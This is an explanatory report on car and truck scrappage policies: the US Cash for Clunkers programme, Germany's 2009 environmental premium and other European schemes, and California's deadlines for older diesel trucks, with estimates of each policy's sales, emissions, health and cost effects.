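Changing when a car is sold also doesn't necessarily change when it is built. Copeland and Kahn found that the programme shifted the production of only about 100,000 vehicles into the third quarter of 2009. Dealers met most of the demand from stock, and more than three quarters of the vouchers went towards 2009 models, which the 2010 range was about to replace. The law also didn't require buyers to choose American vehicles, and just under half of the vehicles they bought came from US factories.

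Copeland and Kahn therefore concluded that the effect on US output was negligible. In a Brookings Institution study described by Streetsblog (2013), Gayer and Parker estimated that the programme moved about $2 billion of output into the third quarter from the following two. NHTSA had claimed that the programme increased output in 2009 by $3.8 billion to $6.8 billion, but even the higher figure is only about 0.05% of the US economy.

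Estimates of the jobs created or saved vary even more. NHTSA estimated 60,000, or about $48,000 per job. Canis cites later studies with estimates from 3,600 to 40,000, or about $790,000 to $71,000 per job. Brookings (2013) found that each job cost much more than under other kinds of stimulus, before counting the value of the cars destroyed.

Mian and Sufi found no effect on employment in cities with more eligible vehicles. Their method could easily have missed one, because a car bought in Oregon may keep someone at work in Michigan. They saw some sign of a recovery in cities with many car workers, which the Center for American Progress cites in the programme's favour. But the government also rescued General Motors and Chrysler that year, and Mian and Sufi warn that the two effects are hard to separate.

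These estimates may miss one benefit. Many dealers were in financial trouble in the summer of 2009, and Canis thinks some might have failed before the end of the year without the programme. A sale made six months early could be worth a lot to a dealer that would otherwise have closed by then. His report gives no estimate of how many dealers the programme saved.

### Smaller cars and lower spending

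The fuel-economy rules worked against the stimulus by influencing which new vehicles people bought. Buyers more often met the rules by choosing a smaller, cheaper car than by paying extra for a hybrid, and the Toyota Corolla became the most popular choice.

Hoekstra and colleagues measured the effect on spending among everyone in their data who bought a new vehicle between July 2009 and April 2010. Eligible and ineligible households were about equally likely to buy over those ten months, so any difference in total spending had to come from the prices they paid. Buyers just on the eligible side of the cutoff paid about $1,600 less on average than those just on the other side. Most of these eligible buyers had not used a voucher, often because they bought after August. Eligibility raised the share of buyers who used one by only about 21 percentage points, so if vouchers caused the whole difference,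 each one reduced spending by about $7,600 ($1,600 ÷ 0.21).

By this estimate, the programme's 677,000 vouchers reduced the industry's revenue by more than $5 billion in total over the ten months. The government had spent nearly $3 billion on the programme to help carmakers.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. When Hoekstra and colleagues ran the same comparison for the year before the programme, buyers on the eligible side were already spending about $800 less. They doubt that this reflects a real difference between the two groups, but say that a cautious reader could reduce the main estimate by up to 40%, which would bring the loss to about $3 billion. An earlier version of *Cash for Corollas* also reported a smaller fall in spending, of about $5,000 per voucher.

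The national total is based on the assumption that people far from the cutoff behaved like those near it. Owners of the least efficient vehicles could get the full voucher for a much wider range of new vehicles, so they had less reason to choose a small one. If only the owners of vehicles rated at 17 or 18 miles per gallon cut their spending, the loss falls to nearly $2 billion, which is still a poor result for a programme intended to raise spending.

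Green and colleagues' working paper estimates that the programme increased spending on new vehicles by $11 billion in the third quarter of 2009. This is consistent with the Texas result because it covers only the months when sales were unusually high. Hoekstra and colleagues also found higher spending at first. They estimate that total spending since July 2009 stayed above what it would otherwise have been until the middle of March 2010, then fell below it. They calculate that a government would need a discount rate of 213% a year for the earlier spending to be worth the later loss.

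### Old vehicles taken off the road

These sales figures don't measure how much use of old vehicles the programme removed. Suppose a voucher persuaded a family to trade in an SUV in August 2009 instead of January 2010. The missing sale in January cancels the extra sale in August. But if a dealer would otherwise have resold the SUV to someone who drove it for another three years, the voucher removed more than three years of use. If the SUV would have been scrapped in January anyway, the voucher removed only five months. A near-zero effect on sales by April 2010 therefore doesn't show that the programme had no effect on the number of old vehicles in use.

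The scrapped vehicles' mileage suggests that many had little time left. They averaged 160,155 miles, while Hoekstra and colleagues use 152,137 miles as the life of a typical vehicle. Still, a car that has outlived the average and can be driven to the dealer isn't necessarily about to fail. If the vehicles would have lasted another two years on average (an invented figure), the programme removed about 1.4 million car-years at $2,100 each. At four years, the cost would be about $1,050 per car-year. Both are well above the $420 per car-year for a $1,000 offer in Delaware, though prices had risen since 1992 and the Delaware programme wasn't also meant to sell new cars.

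Busse and colleagues also tested whether the programme raised used-car prices, as economists had expected a large programme to do. They found no sign that the prices of eligible used vehicles changed, according to Green and colleagues. The programme's small scale helps to explain why. Green and colleagues estimate that Americans owned about 35 million eligible vehicles worth less than $5,000, and the 678,000 traded in were about 2% of that number.

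### What a ton of carbon dioxide cost

The new vehicles averaged 24.9 miles per gallon and the old ones 15.8. Most of this improvement would have happened anyway, because people who replace an old SUV usually end up with something more efficient. Hoekstra and colleagues found an improvement of about 3 miles per gallon, from 22.0 to 25.1, over the new vehicles that the same households would otherwise have bought.

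Each voucher saves 859 gallons of petrol over the life of the vehicle. At the US government's estimate at the time of $33 of damage per ton of carbon dioxide, that saving is worth $253, against an average cost of $4,210 per voucher. This implies a cost of roughly $550 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided.

Most other estimates are lower. Hoekstra and colleagues cite a range of $92 to $288 per ton from Li and colleagues. Streetsblog gives $91 to $301 from Gayer and Parker, who estimated a total saving of 9 to 28 million tons. NHTSA's figure of 9 million tons over 25 years works out to about $317 per ton.

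Part of the difference comes from the old vehicles. Hoekstra and colleagues assumed that scrapping them had no effect on emissions, because other drivers would drive equally dirty cars the same number of miles instead. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. Some people who would have bought a scrapped vehicle presumably bought a newer, cleaner one, while others kept or bought something worse. The more driving in old vehicles the programme prevented, the lower its cost per ton.

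Even the lowest cost estimates are nearly three times the $33 of damage that each ton was thought to do. Brookings concluded that a carbon tax or cap-and-trade system would have cut emissions more cheaply, but that the programme did no worse than some other policies, including the tax subsidy for electric vehicles.

These figures are the government's cost divided by the tons saved, which makes the programme look more expensive than it was for the country. When an owner gave up a car worth $1,000 for a $4,500 voucher, $3,500 passed from taxpayers to the owner, who could spend it on something else. The country lost the $1,000 car, plus the cost of running the programme and of raising the money.

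## Why do estimates for Europe's scrappage schemes disagree?

Within a year, a drop in sales had offset the extra sales from Cash for Clunkers. Germany ran a much larger scheme in the same recession, and several economists have found that most of its extra sales had not been offset by the end of the following year. Yet a German research institute's 2020 review of the evidence called scrappage schemes hardly more than a flash in the pan. The estimates disagree partly because the schemes differed, and partly because economists compared different countries, buyers and cars and stopped counting sales at different times.

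### Germany's environmental premium

Germany's vice-chancellor, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, proposed the scheme in an interview on 27 December 2008, and the cabinet approved it on 14 January 2009. It paid private owners €2,500 to scrap a car that was at least nine years old, and that they had owned for at least a year, and buy a new or nearly new one. The government called the payment an "environmental premium", but its only environmental condition was that the replacement meet the Euro 4 exhaust standard, which practically every new car on sale already did.

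Germany's first budget of €1.5 billion was enough for 600,000 cars. *The Effects of Cash for Clunkers on Local Air Quality* (Helm, Koch and Rohlf, 2023) reports that owners had filed more than 500,000 applications by the end of March, when the government raised the budget to €5 billion. That money ran out on 2 September, after paying for 1,933,090 purchases. The scrapped cars were 14.4 years old on average. *Synthesizing Cash for Clunkers* (Klößner and Pfeifer, 2018) reports that 22 countries spent about €15.3 billion on scrappage schemes between 2008 and 2010, and that Germany accounted for a third of it.

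### How many sales were extra?

Klößner and Pfeifer used a method called synthetic control to estimate what German sales would have been without the scheme. They took eleven European countries that had no scheme and found the weighted average that best matched Germany before 2009. The result was 68% Belgium and 16% Sweden, with most of the rest from Estonia, Poland and the Czech Republic. This average stands in for Germany without the subsidy. As a check, they repeated the calculation for each of the other countries as if it had run a scheme in 2009, and none showed an effect as large as Germany's.

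By late 2009, Germany had registered 1.16 million more new cars than the synthetic Germany. Registrations then ran below the synthetic figure during 2010, reducing the extra sales to about 850,000 by the end of that year. The scheme cost about €5,900 per extra sale.

Klößner and Pfeifer divide the other subsidised sales into 550,000 pull-forwards and 530,000 windfalls. This split is much less certain than the total. Sales dipped by only about 310,000 cars in 2010, but they think some people with no old car to scrap had waited for the rush to end before buying, which would have hidden part of the dip. They separated the two groups by fitting a curve with eleven parameters to 32 months of data. Their earlier draft, *Synthesizing Cash for Clunkers* (Pfeifer and Klößner, 2014), used a simpler model and got 440,000 pull-forwards and 650,000 windfalls. Extra sales were about 850,000 in both versions.

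Helm and colleagues compared German districts that had many old cars with districts that had few, rather than comparing Germany with other countries. They adapted the method from Mian and Sufi's study of American cities. For each additional old car per new car bought in 2005, private purchases in 2009 rose by about 5% of their 2005 level. The average district had 14 old cars for each new one bought, which implies a rise of about 70%, or roughly a million extra sales nationally. This estimate assumes that the relationship stays linear down to a district with no old cars. It means that about half the payments went to people who would have bought a car anyway. In 2010, private purchases returned to their earlier level but didn't fall below it.

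*Scrapping Subsidies during the Financial Crisis* (Grigolon, Leheyda and Verboven, 2015) used monthly sales of individual car models in eight countries. For each country with a scheme, it compared the change in sales with the change in Belgium, which had none. This gave the highest estimate for Germany, about 1.4 million extra sales in 2009.

| Study | Comparison | Extra German sales in 2009 | What happened next |
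|---|---|---|---|
| Klößner and Pfeifer | Weighted average of countries, mostly Belgium | 1.1 million | About 850,000 left at the end of 2010 |
| Grigolon and colleagues | Belgium | 1.4 million | Sales 23% below normal in early 2010 |
| Helm and colleagues | German districts with fewer old cars | 0.9 to 1.1 million, private buyers only | No fall below the earlier level in 2010 |

All three estimates of extra sales in 2009 are around a million or more. Grigolon and colleagues also found a dip in early 2010, which would amount to roughly 220,000 cars if sales had been spread evenly over that year. That would offset only a small part of the 1.4 million extra sales they estimated. The effect on sales in later years is more uncertain.

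### Belgium as a stand-in for Germany

Both cross-country estimates depend heavily on Belgium as a comparison for Germany. If the recession would have hurt German and Belgian car sales differently even without the scheme, that difference biases the scheme's estimated effect.

The US results show how wrong this kind of comparison can be. In *Reassessing Car Scrappage Schemes in Selected OECD Countries*, Lüth (2021) applied synthetic control to six countries, including the United States. He compared US sales with a weighted mix of Denmark (44%), Canada (27%), Sweden (23%) and Latvia (6%), which implied that the extra American sales had hardly shrunk by the end of 2009. But Hoekstra and colleagues found in Texas that about half had gone by then. Their estimate is more convincing because they compared households in the same state during the same recession, so Lüth's method seems to have missed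 a real dip in sales.

This is a reason to doubt the cross-country results for Germany, but not those of Helm and colleagues. Mian and Sufi found a rapid reversal in the United States, while Helm and colleagues used a very similar method and found none in Germany. So the difference between the two countries is probably at least partly real.

Helm and colleagues suggest that the German scheme's size and length may explain the difference, though they can't test this. The share of women among buyers rose from 32% to 38% during the scheme, which they take as a hint that many households replaced a second car they might otherwise have kept for years.

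The length of the scheme also affects how economists label the sales. Suppose a driver planned to buy a car in November 2009 but bought it in March to get the subsidy. Helm and colleagues use annual figures, so they count this as a windfall, whereas a study of the short American programme would count it as a pull-forward. Most of the American reversal happened within ten months, and the German scheme took applications for more than seven months. Many of the German windfalls may therefore be short pull-forwards. Relabelling them wouldn't change the number of extra sales, but the different labels make the published splits between windfalls and pull-forwards hard to compare.

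Estimates also depend on which cars a study covers. Böckers, Heimeshoff and Müller (2012), in *Vorsprung durch Technik*, used past German registrations to forecast what private buyers would have bought without the scheme. They focused on small and upper small cars, which made up 84% of new registrations during the programme, and found a clear rise in demand with only a small contraction afterwards. But if the subsidy persuaded someone to buy a small car instead of a mid-sized one, this method includes the extra small-car sale and omits the lost mid-sized one, so an estimate that is correct for small cars can still overstate the effect on the whole market.

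### When to stop counting

A short follow-up can miss sales lost after a scheme ends, but a long one includes the effects of events unrelated to the subsidy. Lüth followed most countries for about as long after their schemes ended as the schemes had lasted, and he gives Japan as an example of why he didn't go further. Japan's scheme had produced about 1.67 million extra registrations by September 2010, but by late 2011 the net gain had fallen to about a million. Some of that fall was probably due to the Fukushima nuclear disaster of March 2011, which none of the comparison countries had experienced.

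Lüth found that the extra sales almost completely disappeared in only one country, the United Kingdom. Its scheme offered £1,000 from the government if the carmaker added another £1,000. Government spending cuts from 2010 may also have discouraged British buyers, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from pull-forward. His tests couldn't reliably distinguish even the initial rise in British sales from chance.

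Scrappage schemes can be expected to lose some sales years later. According to Lüth, Jérôme Adda and Russell Cooper modelled when households replace their cars and found that the French schemes of the mid-1990s, nicknamed the Balladurette and the Juppette, raised sales at first but lowered them afterwards. Once many owners have swapped an old car for a new one, fewer cars are due for replacement, and sales stay lower until the new cars grow old. A study that ends after a year would measure only the start of this effect.

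Older schemes elsewhere in Europe followed a similar pattern. Grigolon and colleagues cite research finding that a 1997 Spanish subsidy raised sales by 16% at first but by only about 1.2% in the long run. Another study they cite found that Italian schemes raised sales by 97% in 1997 and 51% in 1998, after which sales contracted.

Helm and colleagues have data for Germany up to 2012, a longer period than most studies cover, but they still can't rule out a small loss of sales spread over many years. If the million extra sales were brought forward evenly from the following decade, the loss would be 100,000 a year, or about 8% of normal private sales. That could be hard to detect, and the scheme would have added no sales overall by 2019.

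The sceptical verdict of 2020 comes from the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich. During the pandemic, when some in Germany wanted to repeat the 2009 scheme, *Kaum mehr als ein Strohfeuer* (Leisinger and Rösel, 2020) reviewed 15 studies of scrappage and purchase subsidies. It concluded that such schemes raise sales in the short term but hardly at all in the medium term. The institute's press release, *Scrappage Schemes Are Just a Flash in the Pan*, adds that most studies found no sign of an overall increase in sales.

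The review's own table is less one-sided. It lists a net effect on the market for only nine of the 15 studies, of which four found an increase and five found a small or ambiguous effect. Five of the 15 studies are about the United States, where the evidence for a quick reversal is strongest. A count that mixes countries is weak evidence about Germany, where the studies with the clearest comparisons found that most of the extra sales lasted at least through 2010.

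Some early criticism of the German scheme was weaker still. IWH, a research institute in Halle, put the damage to public finances at about €2.6 billion, but it assumed rather than estimated that the subsidy had caused 500,000 purchases (IWH 2009).

### Limiting the subsidy to cleaner cars

France, Italy, Portugal and Spain had what Grigolon and colleagues call targeted schemes, which subsidised only certain new cars, mainly those with low carbon dioxide emissions. In 2009, for example, France paid €1,000 towards a car that emitted no more than 160 grams per kilometre. Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom subsidised almost any new car. The table gives Grigolon and colleagues' estimates of how 2009 would have differed without the schemes.

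| Country | Targeted? | Total car sales without the scheme | Fuel use per kilometre of new cars without the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No | 40.1% lower | 1.5% higher |
| Netherlands | No | 8.5% lower | 0.6% higher |
| United Kingdom | No | 13.1% lower | 0.4% higher |
| France | Yes | 40.0% lower | 3.8% higher |
| Italy | Yes | 30.3% lower | 3.3% higher |
| Portugal | Yes | 33.2% lower | 2.8% higher |
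| Spain | Yes | 9.3% lower | 2.0% higher |

As a group, the targeted schemes raised sales about as much as the untargeted ones. Sales would have been 30.5% lower without the targeted schemes and 29.0% lower without the untargeted ones. The targeted schemes improved fuel economy much more. New cars would have used 3.6% more fuel without them, but only 0.7% more without the untargeted schemes.

Most of the improvement came from buyers who switched from a car above the limit to one below it. In France, sales of ineligible cars would have been 32% higher without the scheme. Average fuel use among eligible cars hardly changed, since buyers got no extra subsidy for going further below the limit. France also had separate rebates and charges at the time, based on cars' carbon dioxide emissions. Grigolon and colleagues adjust for these, but they favoured many of the same cars, so the French figure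 may include some of their effect.

They also calculate that each extra sale in 2009 cost between €1,965 and €2,923 under the targeted schemes, compared with €5,929 in Germany and €10,748 in the United Kingdom. This comparison is misleading because the formula multiplies the subsidy by all sales of eligible models while a scheme was running, including sales to people who had no old car to scrap and received nothing. For Germany it implies a total cost of about €8.4 billion, when the budget was €5 billion. Dividing that budget by the 1.4 million extra sales gives about €3,500 per sale. For the United Kingdom the formula implies about €2.7 billion, but Lüth puts the whole British programme at less than £500 million, or under £2,000 per extra sale. The same problem affects the figures for the targeted schemes, so the comparison doesn't show whether those schemes were cheaper.

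The limit can make a large difference. In 2020, when Germany was considering a new subsidy, Clean Energy Wire's *Purchase premium scheme for all vehicles would cause rise in CO2 emissions* reported a projection that emissions would rise by 1% if the subsidy covered all cars. They would fall by 28% if it covered only cars that emitted up to 110 grams per kilometre, and by 62% if it covered only battery-powered cars.

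### Who kept the money

A dealer who knows that a customer will receive a €2,500 subsidy can keep some of it by offering a smaller discount. In Germany, this seems to have happened mainly with cheaper cars. Leisinger and Rösel describe a 2016 study by Kaul, Pfeifer and Witte, who found that buyers received about the full subsidy on average, but that prices of cheaper cars fell by less than the subsidy. Lüth adds that subsidised buyers of expensive cars got larger discounts than other customers, on top of the subsidy.

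Grigolon and colleagues also found that buyers got the full benefit in Germany, France and Italy. But this is weak evidence, because they had only list prices, and a dealer can cut the discount without changing the list price.

In Spain, the car industry paid part of the subsidy. Jiménez, Perdiguero and García, as summarised by Leisinger and Rösel, found that dealers raised prices by nearly as much as the industry contributed. On these figures, buyers gained roughly the government's share alone. Governments that require carmakers to match a subsidy, as Britain's did, may therefore get less from them than it appears.

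Leisinger and Rösel report that the German scheme also raised prices for used cars old enough to qualify and lowered them for younger ones. Busse and colleagues had found no such effect in the United States, but the German scheme was much larger relative to the market. By Helm and colleagues' count of older cars, it removed roughly a tenth of those that could have qualified, compared with about 2% in the United States. The higher prices would have kept other old cars on the road longer, offsetting some of the removals.

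Some of the benefit went to other countries. Much of the demand was for small cars that German factories didn't make, and Leisinger and Rösel cite a study that found a considerable gain for the Czech economy. Some German buyers also cut back on other large purchases, such as furniture, so part of the carmakers' gain was a loss for other businesses.

### The old cars and the air

Helm and colleagues also looked at whether the scheme removed old cars that would otherwise have stayed on the road. In districts with many old cars, the number of cars taken off the register in 2009 rose almost as much as new purchases. Used-car sales should have fallen if the subsidy had mainly attracted people who would otherwise have replaced their old car with a better used one, but they didn't. Most of the extra buyers would therefore probably have kept driving their old cars.

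If a million of the scrapped cars would each have run for another three years (an invented figure), the scheme paid about €1,700 for each year of car use it prevented. However, the register can't be used to rule out leakage, because it would show a car as removed whether it was crushed or exported.

Helm and colleagues measured the effect on air quality by comparing changes in pollution between the same districts. Nitrogen dioxide, an exhaust gas that harms the lungs, fell more in districts that had more old cars to replace. The average reduction was 4.7% when they compared the four years before the scheme with the four years from 2009, and 7.0% when they followed the changes year by year and allowed for each district's earlier trend. They found no effect on sulphur dioxide, which comes almost entirely from sources other than traffic, so replacing old cars is a more likely explanation than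 the recession. The results for fine particles were too noisy to be conclusive.

The higher estimate, a 7.0% reduction, may be too high. The extra replacements were only about 2.4% of Germany's cars, and traffic produced about 40% of the country's nitrogen oxides in 2018. If concentrations fell in proportion to emissions, a 7% reduction would mean that these cars had produced more than a sixth of traffic's emissions. Helm and colleagues find 7.0% plausible, using road tests in which the old cars emitted about nine times as much as the new ones. Traffic also affects street-level air more than its share of emissions suggests. Even so, the 4.7% estimate seems safer.

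Using that lower figure, they estimate about 1,500 fewer deaths a year and value this health benefit at €22.7 billion over four years, with a range from €7.7 billion to €38.2 billion. Even the bottom of the range is more than the €5 billion the government spent. More than three quarters of the benefit went to urban areas, where owners were slightly less likely to use the scheme but pollution from each old car affected more people.

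The effect on carbon dioxide is much less clear. The scrapped German cars emitted about 200 grams per kilometre and the new ones 142, but owners who only bought earlier than planned would soon have made a similar improvement anyway. Klößner and Pfeifer estimate that these owners bought about a year early on average. They also argue that many buyers used the €2,500 subsidy to get a larger car than they had planned. In their calculation, the extra emissions from these larger cars over 15 years are almost three times the saving from the early replacements.

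That calculation is fragile because it starts from a difference between actual and synthetic emissions that wasn't statistically significant in their own tests. It also leaves out the 850,000 extra sales, because nobody knows what those buyers would have driven instead. Their 2014 draft said that the scheme had severely hurt the environment. By 2018 they said only that it might have, and they had added a question mark to the title.

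## How did California's deadlines for older diesel trucks work?

California required owners of old diesel trucks to have a soot filter by one deadline and a modern engine by a later one. The car scrappage subsidies in Germany and the United States were voluntary, and most eligible owners never took them.

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution agency, adopted these deadlines in late 2008 as the Truck and Bus Regulation. It had listed diesel soot as a toxic pollutant in 1998 and, in 2000, set a goal of cutting soot emissions 75% by 2010 and 85% by 2020.

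The rule applies to most diesel trucks and buses with a weight rating above 14,000 pounds (6.4 tonnes) that operate in California, including those with another state's plates. *California's Clean Diesel Program* (Cackette and Shao, 2021) puts the total at nearly a million trucks in more than 170,000 fleets. About 400,000 of them are registered in California, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Truck and Bus Regulation*. Separate rules cover city buses and state and local government vehicles.

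### One truck's path through the schedule

A filter does little to reduce nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. Engines that meet the 2010 standard cut both soot and nitrogen oxides by 90% or more. CARB therefore combined a retrofit mandate with a phase-out for the heaviest trucks, rated above 26,000 pounds (11.8 tonnes). The table uses the schedule from CARB's *Enforcement Data* page on the rule. Every deadline fell on 1 January.

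| Engine model year | Filter required from | 2010 or newer engine required from |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 or older | No filter step | 2015 |
| 1994–1995 | No filter step | 2016 |
| 1996–1999 | 2012 | 2020 |
| 2000–2004 | 2013 | 2021 |
| 2005–2006 | 2014 | 2022 |
| 2007–2009 | Fitted at the factory | 2023 |

A heavy truck of model year 2002 probably has a 2001 engine, because the engine is usually a year older than the truck. Its owner had to fit a filter by 1 January 2013 and could then keep using the truck for eight years. From 1 January 2021 the filter was no longer enough, and the owner had to buy a newer truck or put a newer engine in the old one. Fleets of three or fewer trucks had more time, so a driver who owned only that truck could wait until January 2014 to fit the filter, which would then have allowed at most seven years of use.

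The deadlines became stricter over time. A heavy truck with a 1995 engine had to be replaced in 2016, when the engine was about 21 years old, while one with a 2009 engine had to be replaced in 2023, at about 14. The early deadlines probably applied to many trucks that were close to retirement anyway. The last deadlines are more likely to have removed trucks with years of use left.

Owners of trucks rated between 14,000 and 26,000 pounds did not have to install filters first. They had to replace engines from 1995 or earlier by 2015, and the requirement extended to more model years almost every January until 2023.

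### Exemptions and the database behind them

Two exemptions remained after the final deadline, according to CARB's *Truck and Bus Regulation Compliance Overview* (2023). Owners can keep an old truck if it drives less than 1,000 miles a year in California, or if it has a filter and stays within certain regions with cleaner air, where CARB sees less need to cut nitrogen oxides.

Some farm and construction trucks with low mileage used to get extra time, and an owner who had fitted a filter before 2012 could use it as a credit to delay work on another truck. CARB's *Truck & Bus Regulation* page also describes an extension for owners whose replacement truck is delayed by the manufacturer.

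Owners claim these options through an online database called TRUCRS, and those with either of the two remaining exemptions must report every year. Owners of trucks with 2010 or newer engines don't have to report. To find likely offenders, CARB searches registration records for trucks whose model year is too old for the current deadline, then looks up their identification numbers in TRUCRS. If a truck's number isn't there, the truck is probably breaking the rule.

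This check relies on records, without any inspection of the exhaust, so it wrongly flags an owner who fitted a filter but never reported it and misses one who reported a filter and later removed it.

### Why the deadlines moved

CARB postponed the first deadlines before they arrived. According to the California Court of Appeal's *John R. Lawson Rock & Oil, Inc. v. State Air Resources Board* (2018), staff told the board shortly before the rule took effect in January 2010 that the recession had sharply reduced trucking, which lowered pollution and left truck owners with less money for filters. In the amendments that followed, which drew no lawsuits, the board delayed the first deadlines by a year and most engine replacements by at least two. It also dropped the filter requirement for some lighter trucks. For ten years, only engines at least 20 years old would need replacing.

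The next large deadline was 1 January 2014, when each small fleet had to have at least one compliant truck. Heavy Duty Trucking's *CARB Gives Break to Fleets Making 'Good Faith' Efforts to Meet Regulations* (2013) reports that about 140,000 of the 260,000 California trucks subject to the filter requirement had complied. Roughly 100,000 more were lawful only because their owners were using options that delayed the deadline, though CARB staff told the board in October 2013 that the vast majority of the 260,000 already complied. Another 20,000 still needed a filter by the end of 2013, and 15,000 of those belonged to small fleets, which staff said had the least access to capital.

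In November, about seven weeks before the deadline, CARB announced that it would take no action until July 2014 against owners who had ordered a filter or a replacement truck, or who had sought a loan to pay for one. Owners qualified even if their lender had turned them down. CARB also let owners use several other concessions that the board had not yet adopted.

The board adopted the amendments in 2014. They gave small fleets at least one extra year for their second truck and two for their third. Trucks that stayed in regions with cleaner air got one more year for the first step and four for the last. The board said it made the changes because small, rural and low-mileage fleets were still suffering from the recession. Cackette and Shao also attribute them to the failure of some filters on poorly maintained engines.

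The firms that later sued used CARB's projections to show that the amendments would add 21 tons of nitrogen oxides and 1.1 tons of soot a day in 2017, compared with keeping the existing deadlines. CARB expected the difference to disappear almost completely by 2018.

### The firms that had already paid

John R. Lawson Rock & Oil, a trucking company in Fresno, had spent money to meet the original deadlines. In May 2014, the company and the California Trucking Association sued CARB. Firms that had complied told CARB that competitors that had not paid for filters or new trucks were undercutting them on price, and that giving those competitors more time could bankrupt some compliant firms.

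CARB acknowledged that the relief could seem unfair but said it had also helped owners who complied early. The amendments let owners who had already fitted filters keep those trucks longer before needing a 2010 engine, and gave them more time to use their credits.

A trial court ruled for Lawson in 2016, and the Court of Appeal upheld the result in January 2018. Both laws at issue concern the studies an agency must do before it changes a rule. The first required CARB to examine the environmental effects before committing to a change. The court found that CARB had committed itself in November 2013, when it promised not to enforce the existing deadline, months before it published its environmental analysis. The court also found enough evidence of extra short-term pollution to require a fuller study.

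The second law requires an agency to assess how a change will affect businesses. CARB argued that it only had to compare California's trucking industry with the industry in other states. The court held that CARB also had to consider how competition from Californian firms that had not complied would harm those that had. CARB claimed to have weighed fairness between the two groups, but the court found no analysis in the record to support this.

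The court left CARB free to propose the same relief again after doing the required studies. It did not order CARB to keep its deadlines permanently or to compensate the firms that had met them. It also accepted one of CARB's main arguments, that CARB could measure the effect of the change against actual air quality rather than the cleaner air that full compliance would have produced.

The ruling also came too late to undo much of the relief, because the amendments had stayed in force during the appeal. Under the old schedule, nearly every truck needed a filter by January 2016, so by January 2018 even an owner with two extra years had used nearly all of that time. Owners relying on longer extensions, such as the four years for regions with cleaner air, had the most to lose.

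Owners had learned from the relief that waiting could save them money. Suppose a truck has three years of use left and a filter costs $15,000 (both figures are invented). An owner who complies on time pays $5,000 per remaining year. If the deadline slips by two years, an owner who waited needs a filter only for the last year, and may well scrap the truck early instead of buying one. As more owners expect a delay, fewer comply, and the large number who are still unready becomes the argument for granting it.

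The Lawson ruling weakens this incentive a little, since CARB must now study the harm to compliant firms before it gives others more time. But the ruling offers only limited reassurance to a firm deciding whether to buy a filter, because the lawsuit lasted nearly four years and won no money.

### From roadside checks to a registration block

For the deadlines to work, owners also had to believe they would be caught if they missed them. In the early years CARB found offenders mainly through field inspections, tips and complaints. Transport Topics' *CARB Truck and Bus Regulation Compliance Declined in 2015* reports that CARB's 178 enforcement staff carried out about 32,000 inspections that year, including checks of fuel tanks and other equipment. The truck rule alone covered nearly a million vehicles. Compliance among heavy trucks fell by at least ten percentage points in two years, which CARB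 thought was partly because more trucks had reached their deadline.

CARB then began to search databases for offenders. It merged registration records from all 50 states with its own files, grouped the trucks by fleet and investigated the most suspicious fleets first. From 2017 it also made more use of registration holds as a penalty. According to FreightWaves' *California emissions law brings "catch me if you can" era to a close*, a truck's registration was put on hold if its owner didn't answer a notice of violation within 30 days.

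Cackette and Shao report that 23,000 fleets lost their registrations in this way in 2018 and 2019, and that CARB collected more than $5 million in penalties. Even if those fleets paid all of it, the average was only about $220 per fleet, so losing the right to drive their trucks was surely the greater threat.

The California legislature made the registration block automatic in a 2017 law, SB 1. Since 1 January 2020, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has had to check that a diesel truck complies before renewing its registration or transferring it to a new owner. The block first applied to heavy trucks of model year 2000 or older and lighter ones of model year 2004 or older, and in 2023 it reached every truck of model year 2010 or older. The 2002 truck in the earlier example came under it in January 2021. The owner couldn't get around the block by selling the truck to another Californian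 driver, because the DMV would also refuse the transfer.

Owners of non-compliant trucks get a warning with their renewal notice. Some can get a temporary operating permit, but CARB describes this as a final opportunity to comply, not an extension. Because registrations expire throughout the year, the block on renewing them takes effect gradually. FreightWaves' *New California environmental law puts thousands of truck registrations on hold* reported that officials expected thousands more registrations to be blocked in each remaining month of 2020.

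The table gives the main estimates of compliance up to the start of the automatic block. The last figure is calculated from FreightWaves' report that about 80,000 of the 420,000 heavy trucks registered in California did not comply.

| Date | Compliance rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 85% (heavy trucks) | Transport Topics |
| 2015 | 70–75% (heavy trucks) | Transport Topics |
| 2017 | 77% (overall) | Cackette and Shao |
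| 2019 | 88% (overall) | Cackette and Shao |
| Early 2020 | 81% (trucks registered in California) | FreightWaves |

The compliance rate rose from 77% to 88% before the automatic block began, when CARB was choosing which registrations to hold. The rise is good evidence that threatening to withhold registration works, though CARB was also auditing more fleets at the time. The rate for 2020 may be lower because each new deadline reduces compliance until owners catch up, rather than because owners had become less willing to comply. On 1 January that year, heavy trucks with engines from 1996 to 1999 became unlawful even if they had filters, and so did many lighter trucks.

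The automatic block's effect on compliance is harder to measure. CARB's enforcement page gives rates between 71% and 100%, depending on the size of the fleet and where its trucks are registered, and that range is too wide to compare with the earlier figures. A high rate after 2020 would also partly reflect how CARB calculates compliance. It counts only registered trucks, so a truck that loses its registration under the block drops out of the calculation, even if it is still in use.

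### What truck owners got in return

SB 1 also protected owners against future rules, though it didn't change the Truck and Bus Regulation's deadlines. CARB can't require owners to retire, replace or retrofit a truck until 13 years after the model year in which its engine was certified, or until the truck has travelled 800,000 miles, whichever is later. The mileage limit can't extend the protection beyond 18 years. A truck with a 2012 engine was protected from such a rule until 2025, and may be protected until 2030 if it hasn't reached 800,000 miles.

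Because of this guarantee, truck buyers know the earliest date on which a new rule can force their truck off the road, an assurance that Lawson's lawsuit could not give them. But in a report that SB 1 required, CARB (2025) told the legislature that the guarantee had limited its ability to cut emissions from heavy trucks.

### Trucks from other states

More than half of the trucks covered by the rule are registered outside California, so the DMV can't block their registration. CARB can still identify many of them. Most trucks that cross state lines register under an agreement that divides their fees among states by the distance they drive in each, and CARB gets the records every month. It checks the old trucks against TRUCRS, as it does with Californian trucks.

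CARB can find out-of-state trucks more easily than it can stop them. It can inspect and fine them when they enter California, but an owner who rarely visits risks much less than one who needs a Californian registration to work. Some of these trucks are also legally exempt because they drive less than 1,000 miles a year in the state, if their owners report them.

### Checking that the filters still work

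The final deadline took effect in January 2023, but a truck with a compliant engine can still pollute heavily. If a filter that removes 99% of soot fails, the truck's soot emissions can rise a hundredfold. Cackette and Shao cite a CARB projection that malfunctioning trucks would produce 65% of the fine-particle pollution from California's heavy diesel trucks in 2031.

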